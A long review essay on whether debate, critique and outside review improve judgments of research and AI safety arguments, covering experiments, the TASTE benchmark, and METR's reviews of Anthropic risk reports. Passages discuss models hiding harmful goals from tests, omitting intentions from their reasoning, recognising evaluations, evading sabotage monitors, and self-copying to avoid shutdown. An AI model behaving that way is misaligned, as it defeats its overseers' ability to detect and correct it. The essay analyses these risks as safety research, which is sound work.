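| What the judge heard | Right verdicts abandoned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 15% | 45% |
| One AI arguing against the judge's verdict | 51% | 75% |
| One AI arguing for the judge's verdict | 10% | 19% |

The condition in the middle row is close to having a critic that opposes whatever the judge thinks. Judges in these sessions corrected three-quarters of their wrong verdicts but also abandoned half of their right ones, and their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. At those rates, constant opposition would lower the accuracy of any judge who starts right more than about 60% of the time. Judges in debates changed their minds less often, but they were three times as likely to abandon a wrong verdict as a right one.

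People with mainstream beliefs were easier to mislead. When a consultant argued against their correct verdict, only 40% kept it, compared with 61% of the sceptics. The study had no group that only read the sources, so it can't show how much of the benefit of debate came from the arguments rather than the evidence they cited.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers ten scientific and technological discoveries. After debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and their most confident judgments were more reliable. The paper says the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily explain that rise (p = 1.0).

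### Deference and shared errors

Judges may struggle to resist false objections because they can't tell which ones are false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of an answer, models persuaded them equally well of truths and falsehoods. Models had less success arguing for a falsehood when people were already confident of the truth. But confidence offers limited protection, because people were initially at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. A confident judge may therefore be resisting a correct objection.

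*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to give them useful help. Prompts to think critically don't reliably help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged whether AI-written plans and drafts contained errors. They were more accurate when they saw the assumptions behind a plan than when they saw "what if" prompts, but the difference was small, and neither was significantly better than no prompt.

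Reviewers who read the same critique may make the same mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial covered only one paper, so the narrower range could be a coincidence. If the critique caused it, the four ratings are less independent than they appear, and averaging them will remove less error. Reviewers could reduce this risk by recording their own verdicts before they see the critique, as the judges in the COVID-19 study did.

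A critic that resembles the model that wrote the work may also share its errors. If a model wrongly believes that a test covers some dangerous behaviour, a copy of it will probably not object. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models criticised their own summaries more helpfully than smaller models did, even though the larger models' summaries were harder to fault. This is mildly reassuring, but human reviewers decided which criticisms were helpful, so a flaw that neither they nor the model recognised would not have counted. A critic from another developer might help if it doesn't have the same blind spots.

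### AI feedback at a research conference

The largest trial took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews of submitted papers to receive AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, a system of five language models commented on it. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the feedback. Neither the papers' authors nor the other reviewers could see the feedback.

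The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. They adopted about 12,000 of nearly 70,000 suggestions. Two researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. But these cases came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result shows the effect of taking the advice, which most reviewers did not do.

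The trial did not measure whether reviewers reached better verdicts. Average changes in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that chance could explain. Even a clear difference would not have shown which group reached better verdicts, because nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance.

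The researchers also didn't design the system to change verdicts. It didn't see the reviewers' scores, and it was meant to improve existing comments without adding new criticisms. Most of its feedback asked reviewers to make a vague comment more specific. It could also tell a reviewer that the paper already answered their question. That might well affect a verdict, but the system seldom did it because it had to be certain and quote the relevant passage. In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system replied that the paper seemed to include results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

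So the lack of a clear effect on scores is little evidence against AI critics that examine the research itself, which could do more good and more harm. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), which studied the experiences of ICLR reviewers, notes that people may rely too heavily on AI suggestions or reject accurate ones. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), researchers still need to study whether reviewers catch an AI's errors or pass them on. A conference could test this by giving some reviewers, chosen at random, an AI critique of the paper. It could include a few papers with errors known to the organisers and a few that specialists have found sound.

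## How well researchers judge research proposals and claims

Conference reviewers can look at a paper's results, but people choosing between research proposals have only descriptions of planned work. Baig and colleagues designed TASTE to test how well AI models make such choices. They used researchers' preferences as the right answers, so they first had to find out how much experienced safety researchers agree. The researchers hardly agreed on a first reading.

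### Scoring and discussing 135 proposals

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals. It started from 93 real proposals pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, worked out questions that could have prompted them, and wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of selection, mostly by AI models, three proposals remained for each of 45 questions.

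Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Working alone, they scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher). For each question, they also reported weak, medium or strong confidence in their judgments. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

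Two researchers agree if they prefer the same one of two proposals. The comparison leaves out ties, so guessing would produce 50% agreement. Agreement was 53% before discussion, and 68% for strongly confident judgments after it. That rise of 15 points combines the effect of discussion with the effect of discarding less confident judgments. The full results separate the two:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
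|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, agreement was 53% across all judgments and 59% among strongly confident ones. After discussion, agreement was 9 points higher among the strongly confident judgments, but it did not increase across all judgments.

Discrimination seems to have improved, with other researchers' agreement used as a proxy for the truth. Before the discussions, strong confidence did little to predict whether outsiders would share a preference. Afterwards it predicted this much better, partly because agreement on the less confident judgments had fallen from about 52% to about 44%.

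The evidence for this is weak, though. Each stage had fewer than 80 strongly confident comparisons, so chance could easily explain a difference of 9 points. One researcher made more than half of those after discussion, and that person's agreement with outsiders was 62%, compared with 59% for all of their solo judgments. The larger improvements came from six other people, who made 28 comparisons in total.

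Baig and colleagues also checked whether discussion did more than combine two opinions. For the strongly confident judgments made before the discussions, they averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Agreement with outsiders was 57%, no better than before averaging. They infer that the conversations added something the original scores lacked. But nobody rescored the proposals after spending the same time alone, so a second look could have produced some of the benefit.

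Baig and colleagues built the final test from pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, using no proposal more than ten times. They estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs. Most pairs combine answers to different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. When none had, the estimate compares one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both.

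The 77% agreement was therefore measured on unusually clear cases. It also depends on a few proposals and a few people. Without the four proposals that appear most often, agreement falls to about 70% on the remaining 52 pairs. Three of the ten researchers supplied the preferred answer for 79 of the 92 pairs.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, classify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements.

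| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability or novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far a proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

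Self-critique might catch some of the misreadings if it makes reviewers reread the proposal. But reviewers who have misread a proposal usually have no reason to suspect it, while a partner who read it correctly can tell them. Self-critique is less likely to catch missed earlier work, because reviewers can't name a paper they have never heard of.

Researchers may disagree because they have different priorities, not because one of them has made an error. In one discussion, two researchers disagreed about a plan to check whether jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safety training, leave detectable traces. One thought it was a simple and necessary first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. They understood each other's reasons but kept their original rankings.

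The proposals themselves also made agreement difficult. The selection process favoured plans that resembled the human-written ones, and 72% of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3. When two plans are about equally good, a preference for one of them is close to arbitrary, so the instructions told researchers to mark proposals as roughly equal if they had no real preference.

### What agreement leaves out

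Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so TASTE can't show whether the researchers preferred the proposals that would have worked. The ten researchers came from two neighbouring communities, and a conversation between them could spread a mistake as easily as correct it.

The researchers also had only 90 minutes to read and score the 15 proposals in each batch, or six minutes per proposal, followed by about four minutes of discussion for each. With more time, they might have looked up earlier work or noticed that an experiment could not answer the question it was designed for. Their low rate of agreement after ten minutes is therefore weak evidence of how well the same people could judge proposals in a proper funding review.

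The treatment also differed from self-critique because researchers heard another person's objections and could defend their own view, rather than searching alone for reasons to doubt it. A follow-up could randomly assign researchers to discuss the proposals, criticise their own scores, or spend the same time rereading. It could measure accuracy as well as agreement if it used proposals for finished projects whose results were still unpublished.

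### How well models predicted the researchers' preferences

Models had to predict which proposal in each of the 92 pairs the confident researcher had preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60% correct, followed by Kimi K3 with 59%, Claude Opus 5 with 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol with 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Even the 60% could be luck. If all 19 models in the test had guessed independently on the 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score about 60%. The average score was 52%. The better evidence that Fable 5 had some relevant ability is that its score rose when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. Longer reasoning also helped by a similar amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

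Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the best models on general tests of carrying out tasks independently. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the test, scored 56%. So progress on other tasks has not reliably carried over to this one.

Random guessing should score about 50%, so a score well below that could mean that a model detects real differences between proposals but weighs them differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues found signs of this when they asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83) but had little relation to their ratings of novelty. The researchers' preferences correlated more with the models' ratings of novelty (0.36 to 0.51) than with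 the models' ratings of importance (at most 0.23).

The models could therefore identify which ideas the researchers would find new, but gave novelty too little weight to predict the researchers' choices. Looking for more flaws would not necessarily fix this, and it may not need fixing, since a project can be new without being useful.

Models made a more obvious mistake when both proposals answered the same question. They kept favouring the one that answered it more directly, even though they were instructed to judge the proposals on their merits. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points, although the test used only 18 pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities, by up to 25 percentage points on average. A developer can correct for both problems without using self-critique.

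Baig and colleagues gave models the researchers' instructions or examples of earlier judgments, and asked some to imitate a particular researcher and others to give their own opinion. Models had to write about 100 words on their main considerations before stating a probability, which is a mild form of reason generation, but they were not asked to criticise their first choice or debate the other side. Those with access to earlier judgments often used the 100 words to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

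The comparison with people was not quite fair either, because the 77% comes from researchers who had talked to a partner and revised their scores, while the models worked alone from the text. A reasoning model can consider objections as it thinks, so a simulated conversation may add little, but nobody has shown that for this task. The models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals, but this does not show that they would do worse than a researcher working alone.

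### Rating objections to arguments

Many safety arguments depend on conceptual questions, which have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) propose judging the objections to an argument instead of its conclusion. People who disagree about a moral theory, for example, may still agree that a particular objection to it is strong. The dataset contains 951 critiques of arguments about AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects. Experts rated each critique for how central a point it attacks, how strongly it attacks that point, and whether its claims are correct, among other qualities.

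One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall. A better critique is that the second premise is implicitly a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts rated this one between 0.95 and 1.

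After going through the argument step by step, Claude Opus 4 rated the bad objection 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, and its explanation sounds reasonable. A reviewer who relied on this rating would have doubted the argument for the wrong reason. Cooper and colleagues found that reasoning before answering did not usually improve models' ratings, but worked examples led to more thorough reasoning and prevented some of these mistakes.

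The dataset shares some of TASTE's limits. One person, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. When experts' ratings differ widely, they discuss them and may add a new rating if they had overlooked something. A model could also do well for superficial reasons, because long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong, while those by models are disproportionately weak. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider measure of this kind of reasoning that now includes the dataset.

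### Predicting which findings replicate

Judgments of published findings can be checked against a firmer standard, because other scientists can repeat the study. The repliCATS project asks groups of people to predict the outcome of such replications, using a procedure that resembles the one in TASTE. Participants make private estimates, compare and discuss their reasons, then estimate again, and the project averages the final figures. Before giving a best estimate, participants state the lowest and highest probabilities they find plausible, which is meant to make them consider the evidence on both sides.

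Wintle and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, had five groups of five people judge 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences. They correctly classified 84% as likely or unlikely to replicate. People who considered a wider range of reasons tended to be more accurate. This suggests that considering more reasons might improve accuracy, but the study did not randomly assign people to do so, and the more accurate people may have known more to begin with.

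A later test was less successful. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2024) used the same kind of procedure on 100 claims and ran new replications of 29. After discussion, experienced participants classified 61% correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that chance could explain. Beginners changed their estimates more after talking to their peers. Together, the two studies suggest that structured groups can predict replications better than chance, but that their accuracy depends heavily on the material.

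These percentages depend only on which side of 50% each prediction fell, so they do not measure calibration. Someone who gave a 55% chance to every finding that replicated and 45% to every one that failed would score 100% despite being badly underconfident.

It is also hard to say how much the discussion contributed to repliCATS's accuracy. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled four forecasting projects and found that markets correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of 103 findings. That accuracy is between the two repliCATS results, although the markets had no structured discussion and covered different findings.

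### Predicting the results of AI experiments

People seem to find it much harder to predict the outcome of a proposed AI experiment than that of a replication. Someone judging a replication can see the original sample size and the strength of the result, but a proposal contains no such evidence. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had performed better on standard tests. On ideas about language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

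OpenAI's o3 model also did no better than guessing on the full set of questions, even when it could search for related papers. Training on real results helped. A model trained on the outcomes of about 6,000 other pairs, which could also search, was right 77% of the time on the full set and 64.4% of the time on the questions the experts had answered. Many of the ideas were closely matched attempts at the same task, so a reviewer might be better at spotting a hopeless proposal than at choosing between two decent ones.

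Such tests have to use results that the model has not already read, which can be hard to establish. *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* reports in a chart that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised a paper about training models for safety, but that paper came out in December 2025, two months after the model.

Other researchers have used citations to judge research ideas, which avoids the cost and inconsistency of expert opinion. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read short descriptions of 38 papers on training language models and predicted which would gather citations fastest. All three were about equally ineffective. But citations partly measure how fashionable or easy to reuse a paper is, and the test had no human participants for comparison.

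The most realistic test of judgments about proposals is to carry the proposals out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or a language model. In an earlier study, reviewers who read only the proposals had rated the models' ideas as more novel than the experts'. Other researchers then reviewed the results of the work without knowing who had proposed the ideas. Scores fell significantly more for the models' ideas than for the experts', which removed the models' earlier advantage. The first reviewers had apparently missed weaknesses that appeared only when the ideas were carried out. It would be worth testing whether a premortem on the original proposals could have revealed any of these weaknesses.

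## Reviews of real safety arguments

Researchers can test a research proposal by carrying it out, but most safety arguments can't be tested this way. The best evidence of how critique works on real safety arguments comes from case reports, mainly outside reviews of arguments that AI developers have published. These reports can show which faults a reviewer found and whether anybody changed the conclusion, but not whether the revised confidence was right. They also lack a matching argument that wasn't reviewed, so it is hard to tell what the author would have corrected anyway.

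### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Another is that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. If it had missed such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so the argument depends heavily on these two claims.

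METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

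The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their doubt was about discrimination, the ability to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If a company's methods would rate both as "low" risk, readers learn very little from that rating, even when it is correct.

Anthropic gives four reasons for doubting that its models have hidden misalignment, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It says that each reason alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Suppose each kind of evidence is three times as likely to look reassuring when models have no hidden misalignment as when they do. Starting from even odds, four independent pieces of evidence would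 reduce the chance of hidden misalignment to about 1%. If all four depended on the same mistaken assumption, they might count as no more than one, and the chance would be 25%. Anthropic itself lists a possible shared weakness, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic's report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, the company's own AI model. Claude is hardly an independent judge of whether Claude models are safe, whatever faults it found in the assessment.

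### What two reviews changed in 2025

Anthropic had practised this process a year earlier. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the company's models taking harmful actions of their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. The analysis focused on Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when the work began. METR and Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed a draft.

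According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the internal team had access to the same information as those who wrote the report. It checked the facts, redid some of the analysis and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but, like METR, accepted the conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains an unusually detailed record of what changed. An early version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. These totals don't show exactly how many issues Anthropic resolved, because some in the final version were new and Anthropic had also dealt with others that METR raised in conversation. The final version listed no critical issues, which METR defined as those likely to affect the main conclusion.

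The most important correction came from a follow-up question. Anthropic's argument relied partly on the assumption that Opus 4's written reasoning would reveal any harmful plans. That reasoning is less trustworthy if training has penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, since the model may learn to leave them out. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic at first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report.

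The writers could not have found this factual mistake by thinking harder about what they already believed. Staff had misunderstood one another about the training, which became clear only after METR asked questions, even though the internal reviewers had the same access as the writers. A prompt to consider the unknowns might have helped if it had led someone to ask the training team. Anthropic then reduced this kind of pressure in newer models, so the review affected its practices as well as its document (Anthropic, 2025).

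METR also found steps that didn't support the conclusions Anthropic drew from them. For example:

- Anthropic took Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it would be unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought the two had almost nothing to do with each other.
- In one set of trials, auditors had successfully found problems that researchers deliberately trained into a model. METR replied that those problems were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them said little about whether the auditors would notice something subtle.
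- Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR considered this significant because a model might already be able to do these things if the company took no precautions.

Bowman and colleagues say they largely agree with both reviews but don't endorse every concern. They think more discussion could have settled some disagreements, but they preferred to publish without waiting for consensus.

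METR says that one disagreement "slightly reduced" its confidence in the conclusion, but neither METR nor Anthropic put a number on this. Anthropic explains that it did not understand the possible routes to a catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. That may be honest, but without a probability nobody could calculate a Brier score for the report, even if the truth came out. METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions in advance about how its models would perform, which would give it some record of calibration on a related subject.

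### How a conclusion survives a good objection

METR became less confident because it disagreed with Anthropic about whether Opus 4 could hide harmful goals without writing anything about them. Anthropic thought this very unlikely, but METR thought concealment could become something like an instinct, particularly if training had discouraged the model from writing about bad intentions. If so, the tests that found no sign of such goals would be less reassuring.

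An objection like this can matter a great deal without overturning the conclusion. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a model has a 10% chance of having harmful goals before any tests, and a harmless model passes the tests 95% of the time. If a harmful model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of harmful goals to 1.2%. If training has taught harmful models to hide their goals, so that they pass 60% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 6.6%.

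The chance of a catastrophe also depends on whether a model with harmful goals would be able to cause one:

| Harmful models that pass the tests | Chance of harmful goals after a pass | Chance of catastrophe if 1% of harmful models could cause one | Chance of catastrophe if 20% could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.012% | 0.23% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 0.066% | 1.3% |

Accepting the objection makes the estimated risk more than five times as high in both cases. As long as models have limited capabilities, a developer could fully accept the objection and still call the risk low, but with a more capable model, the same weakness in the tests might rule out that conclusion.

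A review that doesn't change the conclusion may still be worth doing, because the developer learns which parts of the argument it can reuse. In both 2025 and 2026, METR relied heavily on the limits of the models' capabilities, the part of the argument that progress in AI is most likely to invalidate. A reader who looked only at the verdicts, "very low" and then "low", could easily miss this.

The objection about tests has also come up repeatedly, though that doesn't mean that anyone knows how to fix the fault. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined the case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and its main disagreement was over how sensitive the alignment assessment was.

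Reviewers don't always accept the argument. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May that the company's report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk could still have been very low. When METR reviewed the company's next assessment of the subject, it agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

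Outsiders have trouble checking the reviewers' work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a more fundamental problem than access is that AI companies don't make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove.

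Occasionally an assumption does turn out to be false. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block dangerous requests, and revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk. That rating had relied on protection that was partly missing.

### Safety cases and confirmation bias

Engineers have written safety cases for decades, and their most notorious failure was an argument that almost everyone expected to succeed. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before, in which they judged a leak of this kind improbable.

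The Nimrod Review, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. Those involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years. BAE Systems handed over its part of the work with more than 40% of the hazards it had identified still open and another 30% unclassified.

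Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She proposed that analysts instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. She also complained that the literature on safety cases was mostly opinion and advice on how to write them, with little evidence that they worked.

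Leveson's explanation fits the experiments in which people searched for flaws mainly in arguments they disliked. But the Nimrod case is also consistent with carelessness or lack of skill. A more sceptical team might have examined the fuel pipes more closely, or it might only have given more pessimistic answers on the same forms. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter, and suggested calling them risk cases to remind the people writing them to look for risks. Anthropic similarly called its 2025 document a risk report, explaining that it was describing the existing risk, not arguing that the risk was acceptable.

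### Recording defeaters

Engineers have since developed a way to record objections to a claim in the safety case itself. Each objection, called a defeater, is a specific reason why the claim could be false or the evidence might not support it. The author writes it beside the claim, and it stays there until somebody shows it is wrong or changes the claim to allow for it.

Suppose a developer claims that an automatic monitor will catch at least 90% of a model's attempts to sabotage computer code. The evidence is that engineers planted 100 pieces of sabotage and the monitor caught 96. A reviewer records two defeaters:

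- Some employees may use the model in ways that the monitor can't see.
- The engineers' sabotage may be easier to spot than the model's own.

The developer can investigate both defeaters. It checks its records and finds that the monitor covers 98% of the model's work. If sabotage is equally likely everywhere, the monitor would catch 0.98 × 0.96, or about 94%, so the claim still holds. The developer then tells the model to write its own sabotage, and the monitor catches only 70 of 100 attempts. The second defeater therefore succeeds, and the developer must improve the monitor or claim much less for it.

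Both defeaters are compatible with the original result, in which the monitor caught 96 of 100 attempts, but that result was weaker evidence for the claim than it first seemed. A reviewer who had only become "less confident" would have lowered their estimate by an arbitrary amount without learning that one worry was minor and the other was serious.

In 2025, METR similarly recommended that Anthropic state which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. Stating this makes it much easier for a reviewer to choose which defeaters to pursue.

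The method can also give false reassurance. In a version developed at Carnegie Mellon University by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, confidence in a claim depends on how many of its known defeaters the author has eliminated. The researchers rightly don't treat this count as a probability. An author can eliminate every known defeater by thinking of only two trivial ones, and if nine of ten have been eliminated, the one left may be fatal. As with the lawyers who listed reasons for losing, much depends on whether the author can think of anything new.

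Language models might help reviewers find defeaters. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and colleagues, 2024) used them to look for defeaters in the safety cases of two systems. The models recovered defeaters that experts already knew about and suggested some feasible new ones. Two systems are too few to give a useful success rate. Because the study measured the defeaters and not reviewers' verdicts, it also can't show whether reading the defeaters makes someone better at telling a sound safety case from a bad one. The practical case for defeaters written by people, which rests mostly on worked examples, can't show this either.

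### When weeks of argument change little

Even a long exchange of good objections may not lead people to agree. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about the risk that AI poses to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute investigated this gap with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran the project in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

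The 22 participants formed two groups of 11, one concerned and one sceptical. Everyone in the concerned group was a specialist in AI or in risks to humanity. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, they read background material, discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

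They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times the sceptics' at the end. Participants also did not expect events to resolve their disagreement soon. One of the best cruxes they found was whether, before 2030, an organisation such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1 point.

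One explanation is that some participants held on to mistaken views. The two estimates are so far apart that at least one group must be using the evidence badly, and months of exposure to the other side did not reveal which. Participants may have examined unwelcome arguments harder than welcome ones, as the students in Edwards and Smith's experiments did. Some had also worked on the subject for years and may have found it hard to abandon their position in front of opponents.

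The other explanation is that the groups started from different assumptions, which can lead even careful reasoners to disagree about what the same evidence means. The researchers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or hadn't made an effort. The groups mostly expected similar things in the next few years but disagreed about what would happen later. Sceptics tended to think that an extraordinary outcome needed very strong evidence and that people would have time to respond to problems. Concerned participants thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous unless shown otherwise.

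The answers about the more distant future support this second explanation. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years. When the researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over that period, including a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute was evidently about how quickly things would happen. But sincere, well-informed people can still be badly wrong, so these answers don't rule out entrenched error.

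The project was also a hard test of persuasion, because the researchers selected participants for their disagreement, and people with firm views are probably the least likely to change their minds. No comparison group spent the same time reading alone, so even the small changes may not have come from the discussions.

More movement wouldn't necessarily have been better. If everyone had settled on 10%, the sceptics would have raised their estimates about 80-fold and the concerned group would have halved theirs, but nobody could say whether the average judgment had improved. The participants did clarify where they differed. That could help reviewers of a safety argument too, if it leads them to a test they can run before the developer has to decide.
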